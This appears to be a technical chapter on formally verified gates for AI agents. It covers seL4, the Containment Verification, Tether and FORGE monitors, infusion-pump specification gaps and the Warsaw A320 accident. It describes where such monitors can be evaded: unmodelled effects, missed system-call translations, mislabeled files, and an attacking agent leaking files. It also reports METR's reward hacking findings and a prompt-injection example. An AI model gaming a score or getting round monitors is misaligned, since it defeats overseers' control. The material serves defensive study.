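*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof of this kind for a real operating-system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware, such as managing memory and access rights. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

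The proof uses three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, an executable specification of how it does it, including all the data structures, and the C code itself. In the abstract specification, for example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification narrows this to a fixed order of priority, and the C code implements that order with queues. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

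In the model, user programs can change any memory they have access to in any way, so the proof covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs. It would also cover an AI system running as a user program on seL4. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no program can take it over by sending a malformed request.

The proof is 200,000 lines long, and a program called Isabelle checked each step. It took about 20 person-years, including 11 for work specific to seL4, whereas designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel would take only 6 person-years, because they could reuse their tools. Much of the effort went into more than 150 invariants, facts that hold before and after every operation, like $l \le n$ in the pump. A new feature can break many of them. After one change that affected less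 than 5 percent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. These figures show why Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small matters in practice. A gate like the pump's would take far less work to prove than seL4, but a system the size of GCOS III would have taken far more.

Verifying the C code also revealed 144 defects, in addition to 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed before the verification began in earnest. Most were simple, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, a line of code checked for the wrong number when testing whether the hardware had reported "no interrupt". The two counts don't show how proof compares with testing, because the kernel had been tested less thoroughly than it was later verified.

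The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. It covered 7,500 lines of C and left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler. It also proved that the kernel enforces its access rights. Trustworthy Systems still lists the assembly code among the assumptions, and adds that the proved properties may not include everything users expect of the kernel.

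Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is much easier to reason about than the C code, and a third of its size when both are written in the same notation. This is a good answer for a kernel, whose specification describes operations inside a computer. It is less reassuring for a pump, because its two limits may be wrong for the patient even though they are easy to read.

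### Bugs in verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to coordinate, for example to keep copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which already had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found the bugs through code review and testing, and many were serious enough to crash servers, return wrong results to users or invalidate the proofs' guarantees. Each bug came from a violated assumption about something that the proof relied on.

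The paper's most useful finding is that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer (the code that connects a verified program to the rest of the computer), as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, after looking there for more than eight months.

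The MIT CSAIL lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a specification can be wrong by guaranteeing too little or too much. Their example is whether the system carries out each request at most once. Omitting this guarantee could matter for the infusion pump. If the hospital's network sends a command twice by mistake, the original specification permits both doses as long as they stay within the limits.

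The paper contrasts the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many found in unverified ones. Jones (2017), replying in the same mailing-list thread, objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, since what matters is which technique produces the most reliable software for a given budget. The study doesn't answer that question. However, a hostile AI system would search its gate for flaws, so it is valuable to know where the remaining flaws can be. A proof lets engineers concentrate their testing on the specification, the shim layer and the tools.

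### A verified framework for AI agents

The industry leaders, officials and researchers consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security priorities. *Containment Verification* applies formal verification to the agentic framework, the program that turns a language model's output into actions. Nobody can prove much about the model, but the framework is conventional software, so the methods used to verify seL4 can be used on it.

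The proof treats the AI as a procedure that has no code and may return any value of a fixed type called Action, which lists the kinds of action the framework can perform, with their arguments. Since the proof checker has no information about which action will come next, it accepts the proof only if the framework behaves correctly for every possible action.

The policy is a predicate $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on the framework's state $s$ before a step, the proposed action $a$, the event $e$ that the framework emits, and the state $s'$ afterwards. When the framework refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect. The proof uses an abstract machine $M$ and a concrete machine $I$, each with its own version of the policy, and the main theorem rests on two assumptions:

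- The abstract machine obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- The concrete machine refines the abstract one. Here the relation has to match the events as well as the states, and whenever an abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step must obey the concrete policy.

The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the concrete machine, with whatever actions the AI chose. Refinement guarantees that the abstract machine has a matching run with the same actions. The first assumption implies that this abstract run obeys the abstract policy at every step, and the second then implies that the concrete run obeys the concrete policy at every step.

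Both assumptions have machine-checked proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. But the theorem is about events in a model, so it extends to the real world only if every effect the AI can have appears in the model as an event. The paper calls this condition effect exclusivity. It is a form of complete mediation, and the paper does not prove it.

PocketFlow, the framework in the paper's test, has about 100 lines of code. A workflow is a graph of steps, and each action determines which step comes next. The interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its own workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. The theorem covers a Dafny version of PocketFlow's main loop, which Dafny's compiler translates into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled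 program recorded only permitted events.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what each action can do. If the approved tools include one that runs arbitrary commands, the agent can use it to do almost anything without violating the policy. The paper warns that a general command tool reduces the guarantee to whatever that tool allows.

*Containment Verification* lists three sources of failure in a deployed system: the refinement proof may fail, a real effect may bypass the modelled interface, or the policy may not capture what people intended. Dafny reports a failed proof before deployment, so the remaining risks are the other two, along with errors in Dafny itself and in the small unverified program that converts the model's text into actions. As an example of a flaw that could open a bypass, the paper cites Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed in April 2026. It had been in the Linux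 kernel for nearly a decade and let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine.

The paper argues that its guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems become more capable. The theorem does hold at any level of capability, but if a bypass exists, the protection weakens in practice because a more capable system is more likely to find it.

### An empty predicate that passed every check

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploring the code and Claude Opus 4.7 doing most of the writing. This saves the labour that made seL4 so expensive, and Dafny checks each proof, so an invalid one does no harm. A bad specification is more dangerous, because Dafny accepts a valid proof even if the property it proves is useless. For example, a model that has read the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does. To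 prevent this, the standard procedure uses what the paper calls an information barrier, withholding the code from the model while it writes the safety property.

Each specification also had to pass three quality checks before the final proof:

1. Dafny can read the specification and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
2. The proof fails when the pipeline removes its content and leaves only an empty shell. If an empty proof succeeded, the specification would demand nothing.
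3. The proof fails when a language model inserts a plausible error into it. If it still succeeded, the specification could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

The paper reports four runs on two workflows, with and without the information barrier. In one workflow, an agent reads files, and in the other, an agent looks up documents to answer questions. Every path through both workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

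One of these successes was hollow because the safety property had no rule about documents, even though the document agent may open only those on an approved list. The template for the property had fields only for files read, tools called and steps taken. With the barrier in place, the model treated opening a document as a tool call, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list restricted which documents could be opened.

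Without the barrier, the model had access to code that treated documents and tool calls as different things, so it left the record of tool calls empty. The predicate "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then vacuously true, because there were no recorded tool calls to check. The specification therefore allowed the agent to open any document. Similarly, a pump whose firmware never recorded a dose would satisfy the rule that every recorded dose is below the limit.

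The quality checks missed the problem because they test the main body of the proof, and the empty predicate was in a consequence of it. The paper proposes also checking that each predicate applies to something in at least one state the system can reach, which would have caught this case. That check would not catch a predicate that applies to the wrong thing, so someone also needs to confirm that "tool call" stands for "document" in the version written behind the barrier. The mismatch shows that a rule can restrict nothing even when its proof is valid and all the quality checks pass. Because it is a single case, it does not show how often specifications written by language models are empty.

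### Tether

Coding agents usually need a command line that can run any program, which *Containment Verification* warns about. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such agents. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report's file, and uploads the file again with the same command. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, which it can't do by reading the commands.

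Tether first runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and translates them into 11 abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Every file is labeled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and copying a file passes its label to the destination. If the policy allows all the abstract actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards them. In the example, the report's label changes to Sensitive after the copy, so the policy blocks the second upload.

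The policy language is embedded in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The definition that the monitor runs is therefore the same one that the proofs are about, which avoids a separate refinement proof for the policy. Four theorems hold for any policy in the language:

- Adding a permissive rule cannot override another rule's refusal.
- No other rule can bypass a policy that has been marked as required.
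- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

These theorems help people combine rules predictably, but they don't show that any particular policy is good. Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. The invariants hold for any permitted sequence of abstract actions, however long.

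| Invariant | What holds on every permitted run |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without secret data never receives any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain higher privileges |
| System integrity | Protected system files stay unchanged, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After the agent has seen such data, only temporary cache files remain as exceptions |
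| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local machines; sensitive data may also reach the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data reaches a blocked address |
| Host allowlist | If a task lists permitted addresses, the agent contacts only those, local machines and the application's services |

Such invariants partly remedy the hollow specification in PocketFlow, because people can check seven short statements more easily than 24 rules with many exceptions. The invariants about secrets also refer to where the data actually flowed in the sequence of actions, so a policy that didn't update its labels would fail the proof even if the labels looked fine. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

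The theorems do not cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, the label doesn't change, so the policy, even when correctly enforced, allows an upload that it should have refused. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software, the network filter and Lean itself.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations with known correct translations, carrying out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and comparing the monitor's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to leak a confidential file or alter a protected one. Its success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether. One early gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The gaps were in the translation, which the theorems don't cover, just as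 the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the verified protocols. Zero successes on ten tasks with one attacking model is encouraging, but a stronger attacker may find more gaps.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5, given the same policy in its instructions, caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs. The test favours Tether in two ways. First, the scope excludes background processes, databases and attacks that depend on the meaning of a text, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other would require a monitor that can judge content. Second, they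 refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so it may block more harmless work elsewhere.

The theorems also take the initial labels as given. People assign these labels through rules about file names and locations, and by default a file that matches no rule starts as Public. If such a file contains a password, the agent can read it and upload it to any address that isn't blocked without violating any of the seven invariants.

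## How an enforced specification can miss the intended safety

Tether's theorems take the labels on files as given, and every gate depends on similar assumptions about the world outside it. Requirements engineers have a short formula for this dependence, which shows where a safety argument can fail even when the gate works perfectly.

### World, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the framework behind the formula in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, the paper distinguishes the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the real world that matters to the project. Zave writes that requirements are only about the environment. For the infusion pump, the requirement is about the patient's body, and the firmware is only a means of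 meeting it.

In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the result as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

$$W, S \vdash R.$$

Here $R$ is the requirement, a written version of the intended safety. $W$ is a list of assumptions about the world, and $S$ is the specification that the machine obeys. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $W$ and $S$ together. For the pump, the three parts might be:

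- $R$: the patient never receives more than 10 mg of the drug in any hour, or more than 100 mg in any 24 hours.
- $S$: the rate never exceeds 10 mL per hour, and the total for a calendar day never exceeds 100 mL.
- $W$: each millilitre contains 1 mg of the drug, the pump delivers the volume that the firmware counts, and the patient gets the drug from no other source.

The hourly half of the argument is valid. At most 10 mL leaves the pump in an hour, each millilitre contains 1 mg, and nothing else adds to the dose, so the patient receives at most 10 mg. If any item in $W$ is false, this conclusion no longer follows, even though $S$ still holds. The daily half is invalid even if all of $W$ is true, because the limit in $S$ applies to each calendar day, while the limit in $R$ applies to any 24-hour period.

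Enforcement only makes $S$ true. Refinement proofs, secure boot and attestation give the hospital more confidence that $S$ holds, but they provide no evidence about the drug's strength or other sources of it, and they cannot supply a missing step in the argument from $S$ to $R$.

Writing the argument formally doesn't guarantee that it is useful. Contradictory assumptions entail everything, so if $W$ includes both the assumption that the patient gets the drug only from this pump and a description of a nurse injecting it, the formula holds for any $R$. The proof would be valid but worthless, like the one about PocketFlow's empty list of tool calls.

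*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as a restricted form of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. This lets someone program the pump's gate without ever seeing a bag of the drug. But a person who works only from the specification has no reason to notice that an assumption about the bag is wrong.

### Three overdoses with a working gate

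Suppose a nurse hangs a bag that contains 10 mg of the drug per millilitre instead of 1 mg. The AI system requests 10 mL per hour for one hour. The rate and the total are within the limits, so the gate allows the command, and the patient receives 100 mg, the intended daily maximum, in an hour. If the requests continue, the gate refuses them only after 100 mL, when the patient has received 1,000 mg. Neither the AI system nor the gate has made an error, because neither has any information about the bag.

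The hospital could add a scanner that reads the concentration from the bag's label, and write the limits in milligrams. With $c$ for the concentration in mg per mL and $M$ for the milligrams already counted that day, the test becomes

$$c \cdot r \le 10 \quad \text{and} \quad M + c \cdot r \cdot d \le 100.$$

The gate would now limit the stronger drug to 1 mL per hour. However, safety now also depends on the label being right, and a labeling mistake in the pharmacy would cause the same overdose as before. The scanner is an improvement only if mislabeling is less common than loading the wrong bag.

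The second overdose can happen without anyone making a mistake. On Tuesday the pump has delivered nothing by 14:00. The AI system then runs it at 10 mL per hour until midnight, which uses up Tuesday's 100 mL. The counter resets to zero at midnight, and the AI system continues at the same rate until 10:00 on Wednesday. Every command passes the check, but the patient has received 200 mL in 20 hours, twice what the requirement allows in 24 hours.

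A rolling window would fix this. With $r(u)$ for the pump's rate at time $u$, measured in hours, the daily limit becomes

$$\int_{t-24}^{t} r(u)\,du \le 100 \quad \text{for every time } t.$$

This rule is still a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but the gate has to store the deliveries of the past 24 hours instead of a single total. It also has to check the total throughout a proposed command, not only at the end, because the total may peak halfway through if a large delivery from the day before starts to drop out of the window then.

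For the third overdose, imagine another pump on the other side of the bed, with the same drug and the same firmware. Each gate allows 100 mL per day, and together they allow 200 mL, at up to 20 mL per hour. A proof about either pump remains valid. But if $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two pumps' daily totals, $V_1 \le 100$ and $V_2 \le 100$ imply only that

$$V_1 + V_2 \le 200.$$

The pumps could share a count, as the accelerators in the flexHEG proposal do, but they would then need a connection and a rule for what to do when it fails. The hospital could instead avoid the need for communication by giving each pump half of the allowance, but then a patient who needs 80 mL from one pump couldn't get it even when the other was idle. Neither arrangement counts an injection that a nurse gives by hand.

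### Kinds of gap

The gap can take several forms, which overlap.

| Kind of gap | What the gate checks | What matters to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Measured proxy | How far the motor has turned | How much of the drug has entered the vein |
| Missing variable | Volume | Volume and concentration |
| Wrong time window | The total since midnight | The total over any 24 hours |
| Interaction between systems | This pump's deliveries | Everything the patient receives |
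| Changed environment | A limit chosen on Monday | How the patient's body handles the drug on Thursday |
| Meaning that the gate cannot observe | A well-formed command | Whether the chart behind the command is true |

The motor's turns are a good proxy for the dose until the needle slips out of the vein. The operation counts in the flexHEG proposal are a much looser proxy for a model's dangers. In Zave and Jackson's framework, a designation links a formal term to the world. It is an informal description of what the term refers to, according to the University of Waterloo. For example, the term $V$ might designate "the volume delivered since midnight". A proof checker can confirm that the firmware handles $V$ correctly, but it cannot confirm the designation, because that is a statement in ordinary language about tubes and fluid.

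A changed environment is harder to notice than a missing variable, because the specification may have been adequate when the hospital adopted it. At a constant rate of infusion, the level of a drug in the blood settles at the point where the body removes the drug as fast as the pump supplies it. With $k$ for the clearance, the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug per hour, this level is

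$$L = \frac{c \cdot r}{k}.$$

If the patient's kidneys start to fail and $k$ falls by half, the same permitted rate produces twice the level. The commands, the firmware and the log all look the same as the week before. The change would show up in a blood test but not in another test of the gate.

Even with perfect dose sensors, the gate can approve a dose based on a wrong record. The AI system may request a high dose because the chart records severe pain, but someone may have entered that score for the wrong patient. The gate could check that the chart contains a score, but not that the score is correct. In a related case, no single message showed why the scheduling assistant chose the meeting slots that revealed a job interview.

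Each way a specification can miss the intended safety calls for a different repair. A better sensor helps when the specification relies on a proxy for what matters, while a wrong time window needs only a new formula. A limit set for a patient whose condition changes should expire, so that somebody reviews it. When safety depends on what a text means, the gate has to rely on the judgment of a person or a classifier.

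### The Warsaw accident of 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 64 passengers and six crew, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the two pilots died. For about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, the aircraft's computers held back two of its three braking systems because the aircraft did not yet meet their definition of being on the ground. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the definition and a second-by-second record of the landing.

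The two systems were the ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and the thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the computers released them only when sensors indicated a landing. Write $C_L$ and $C_R$ for the statements that the shock absorbers of the left and right main landing gear are compressed, and $w_L$ and $w_R$ for the speeds of their wheels in knots. Once the pilots had selected them, the devices deployed under these conditions:

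$$\text{spoilers: } (C_L \wedge C_R) \vee (w_L > 72 \wedge w_R > 72), \qquad \text{reversers: } C_L \wedge C_R.$$

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The wheel brakes had a separate condition and worked only once the wheels were turning fast enough.

The requirement behind these predicates is that the devices stay closed in the air and open promptly on the ground. Prompt opening depends on the assumption that an aircraft on a runway will soon press down on both main legs or spin up the wheels on both sides.

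That assumption failed because of the weather and the way the crew responded to it. Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. The crew followed their airline's manual and approached about 20 knots faster than normal, to have speed in reserve. Ladkin's notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that if the expected loss of speed doesn't happen, the aircraft lands fast and its wings keep producing lift over the runway. The tower had reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by the time of the landing it had swung behind the aircraft, creating a tailwind of about 18 knots when the permitted maximum was 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

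| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Reverser levers at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left shock absorber compresses, at 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully raised |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
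| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | End of the runway, at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Embankment |

The test for being on the ground performed worst when braking was most urgent. Because the aircraft was fast, its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left landing gear leg did not bear enough load to pass the test until the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. The spoilers would have removed the lift and pressed the leg down, but they could not rise until the leg bore that load. The alternative condition, based on wheel speed, did not help, perhaps because the tyres were sliding on a film of water, which can keep wheels from spinning up. The pilots could not override the computers.

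Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warns that nobody can judge without numbers whether a computer's behaviour really mattered in an accident. A rough calculation suggests that it did here. After the left leg compressed, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. Stopping at that rate from 170 knots, or 87.5 metres per second, takes

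$$\frac{87.5^2}{2 \times 2.1} \approx 1{,}820 \text{ m}.$$

When the right wheels touched down, 2,030 m of runway remained. Immediate braking might have stopped the aircraft in time, but a delay of less than three seconds would have used up the margin, and the spoilers and reversers took a few seconds to deploy.

The Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. It found that the pilots could and should have broken off the landing, given the tailwind, their speed and how far along the runway they touched down. It listed the design of the braking logic as a further influence, along with a manual that did not explain how much extra runway a fast landing needs. The accident was therefore not purely a failure of specification, but the Commission also found that the aircraft was in working order. The computers withheld the brakes as the rule required, which makes those nine seconds a clear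 case of a specification gap. Unlike the pump's gate, which permitted an unsafe action, this rule blocked an action that was needed for safety.

Stating the rules more formally would have solved only part of the problem. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the operating manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and omissions. But a precise condition on two shock absorbers would still have kept the spoilers down in Warsaw.

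The Commission recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated. Regulators later required a change to the conditions for raising the spoilers instead, in directives that do not mention Warsaw. The change, called phased lift dumping, partly raises the spoilers when only one main leg is on the ground and the pilots have selected reverse on at least one engine. Airbus issued instructions for it in January 1995, according to an Australian directive, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997). The DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) made it compulsory in France, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) did so in the United States. In Warsaw, the pilots selected reverse five seconds before the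 left leg compressed, so the new rule might have raised the spoilers earlier if the right leg stayed compressed until then.

Airbus' *Safety First* (2010) describes a further revision, made because the existing rule was too strict for some landings and too loose for others. Some aircraft overran the runway because a lever in the wrong position kept the spoilers down. Others bounced on landing because the pilot had not yet reduced engine power. When the pilot reduced it during the bounce, the spoilers rose while the aircraft was in the air, and it fell from a height of 5 to 15 feet. The new version tolerates more lever positions. It also raises the spoilers partway at the first touchdown, which makes the bounce smaller. In Airbus' simulations of about a dozen hard landings, this reduced the average load at the second touchdown from 3.2 to 1.7 times the force of gravity.

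More than 16 years after the accident, engineers were still refining how to determine whether an aircraft is on the ground, which is a far simpler question than whether a patient or a computer network is safe.

### Why optimisation makes a gap worse

The landing of flight 2904 defeated the test by accident. Many AI systems search for the plan that scores best on some measure, and such a search can find a gap in a test that chance would almost never hit.

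Suppose a gate permits 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. A system that picks a permitted plan at random chooses a harmful one with probability

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Now suppose the system picks the highest-scoring plan, and the harmful plans score higher than all the others. It then chooses a harmful plan every time, although the gate and the number of harmful plans are the same in both cases.

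Real systems usually fall in between, because they examine only some of the options. If a system draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the best one, it chooses a harmful plan whenever it has drawn at least one. The probability of this is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$.

| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

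A gap in the specification that seems negligible with a weak system can therefore become almost certain to cause harm with a stronger one, even if the stronger system is no more hostile. Random testing would give little warning. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 random plans would miss all of the harmful ones about nine times out of ten. Even an accurate estimate of that rate would not show which plan a maximiser will pick.

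The calculation assumes that harmful plans score well. If the score is unrelated to harm, the best-scoring plan is harmful only once in 10,000 cases, however many plans the system examines. If the score penalises the harm, searching makes a harmful choice less likely than picking a plan at random would. The case for concern is therefore only as strong as the reasons to expect harmful plans to score well.

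A limit such as the pump's is worth enforcing only if something might push the dose up, and the same pressure favours plans that the limit fails to cover. If the drug is an opioid painkiller and the hospital scores the AI system by how little pain patients report at ten in the morning, the plan that delivers 200 mL around midnight may well score best, because the score doesn't measure how much the patient's breathing slows. The AI system could choose this plan without wanting to harm anyone or knowing that it had found a loophole.

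Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designers wanted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, documented it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead of calculating its own. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

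These tests show that a model can find gaps in a specification without anyone asking it to. Because the goal in the tests was a high score, they don't show how often an agent at work would exploit a gap in a gate's specification. The effect of seeing the scoring code is also relevant to gates, because their designers normally assume that an attacker knows the policy.

### How far a narrow permitted set helps

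A common reply is that a gate can limit the damage from a gap that nobody has found, as long as it permits very little. Write $h(\tau)$ for the harm that a trace $\tau$ causes. The worst that any system can do while obeying the specification $S$ is

$$H(S) = \max_{\tau \in S} h(\tau).$$

Removing traces from $S$ can lower this maximum but never raise it. The bound holds however the system chooses, even if it is a perfect maximiser.

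With the right bag and no other source of the drug, the pump's flawed daily limit lets the AI system deliver at most 200 mL in 24 hours. Without the gate, a motor capable of 1,000 mL per hour could empty a 500 mL bag into the patient in half an hour. Hanging smaller bags would lower the maximum further, even if the firmware failed.

*Containment Verification* makes the same case for AI agents. Its examples of severe failures include unauthorised network traffic, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, destruction of files and tampering with monitoring. Each requires the agent to affect something outside itself. If the framework has no payment action and no other route exists, the agent cannot make a payment, however clever its plan. The paper compares this to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

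However, narrowing the set of permitted plans does not necessarily make harm less likely. Suppose the hospital cuts the 1,000,000 permitted plans to 10,000, and one of the 100 harmful plans survives. A system that chooses at random still picks a harmful plan once in 10,000 times, as before, and a maximiser whose score favours the surviving harmful plan still picks it every time. The hospital gains only if that plan does less damage than the harmful ones it removed, or if the set is now small enough for people to examine in full. A menu of 20 fixed doses, each approved by a pharmacist for this patient, would leave very few harmful plans for a search to find, but the AI system could then do little beyond choosing from the menu.

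A narrow rule protects people only when refusing an action is safe. The A320's spoiler rule was narrow, and it kept the spoilers down while the aircraft used up 755 m of runway. For a patient who depends on the drug, the harm $h$ of a trace in which the gate refuses everything may be as great as that of an overdose.

Even a short list of allowed actions can permit a wide range of effects if one of them is sending text. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness and deception from its guarantee because its predicates apply to an action's type and arguments, not to the meaning of a text. If the hospital disconnected the AI system from the pump and allowed it only to send messages to a nurse, the system could still falsely report that the patient is in severe pain. The nurse might then give an injection that no gate counts.

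## Writing specifications for AI agents and measuring what they achieve

The infusion pump's two limits left out the strength of the drug, the reset at midnight and the second pump. Engineers can find many such omissions in advance with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation. They begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death. They then diagram everything that controls the process, showing the commands each controller gives and the information it receives. The pump's diagram would include the nurse, the pharmacy and any other pump at the bedside, because all of them affect how much of the drug the patient gets.

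Next, the engineers go through the commands one at a time and look for four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Example with the pump |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that is needed | A patient who depends on the drug gets none |
| Somebody gives a command that is unsafe | The pump runs at 10 mL per hour with a bag of the stronger drug |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A new dose starts before the last one has worn off |
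| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The infusion continues past midnight into the next day's allowance |

For each hazard, analysts work out how it could arise, for example because the AI system has the wrong patient's chart, and write a constraint to prevent it. Some constraints become rules for a gate, while others require a better sensor or a change in the nurses' routine. The analysis can still miss a hazard that nobody thinks of.

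### From a hazard to a rule about email

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read documents and send emails, and wants to keep confidential information from outsiders. The information could leak through prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction in text the agent will read. The company therefore adopts a rule that the agent must not send an outsider any email that contains sensitive data and has been influenced by untrusted text.

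Before anyone can formalise this rule, the designers have to decide which actions the agent can take. A general command line would allow almost anything. If the agent can only open files and send emails, email is the only outgoing action the gate has to check. If each email has separate fields for the recipient and the text, the gate can tell from the recipient field whether the email is going to an outsider. The rest of the rule depends on what happened earlier in the run.

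*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that can enforce such a rule. FORGE records each run as an event graph, in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node. An arrow leads from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A simple log would show only the order of events, which is weak evidence of influence when several agents are working at once.

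The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database. Write $U(e)$ if event $e$ brings in untrusted text, $C(e)$ if it brings in confidential data, $D(e,f)$ if $e$ may depend directly on an earlier event $f$, and $X(a)$ if action $a$ is an email to an outsider. The policy is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
T(e) &\leftarrow U(e), & \qquad S(e) &\leftarrow C(e),\\
T(e) &\leftarrow D(e,f) \wedge T(f), & \qquad S(e) &\leftarrow D(e,f) \wedge S(f),
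\end{aligned}
$$

$$\mathrm{Deny}(a) \leftarrow X(a) \wedge T(a) \wedge S(a).$$

The arrow means "if". An event is tainted, $T(e)$, if it brings in untrusted text or depends on a tainted event. The rules for sensitive events, $S(e)$, work the same way. Because these definitions refer to themselves, they cover chains of influence of any length. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite graph, so the gate always gets an answer.

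In the example that Palumbo and colleagues use, a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data.

| Event | Tainted | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the document | no | no |
| The agent opens the document | no | no |
| The document's text arrives | yes | no |
| The agent opens a confidential file | yes | no |
| The file's contents arrive | yes | yes |
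| The agent tries to email an outsider | yes | yes |

FORGE blocks the email. If the agent had never opened the confidential file, the policy would have allowed an email to the same address.

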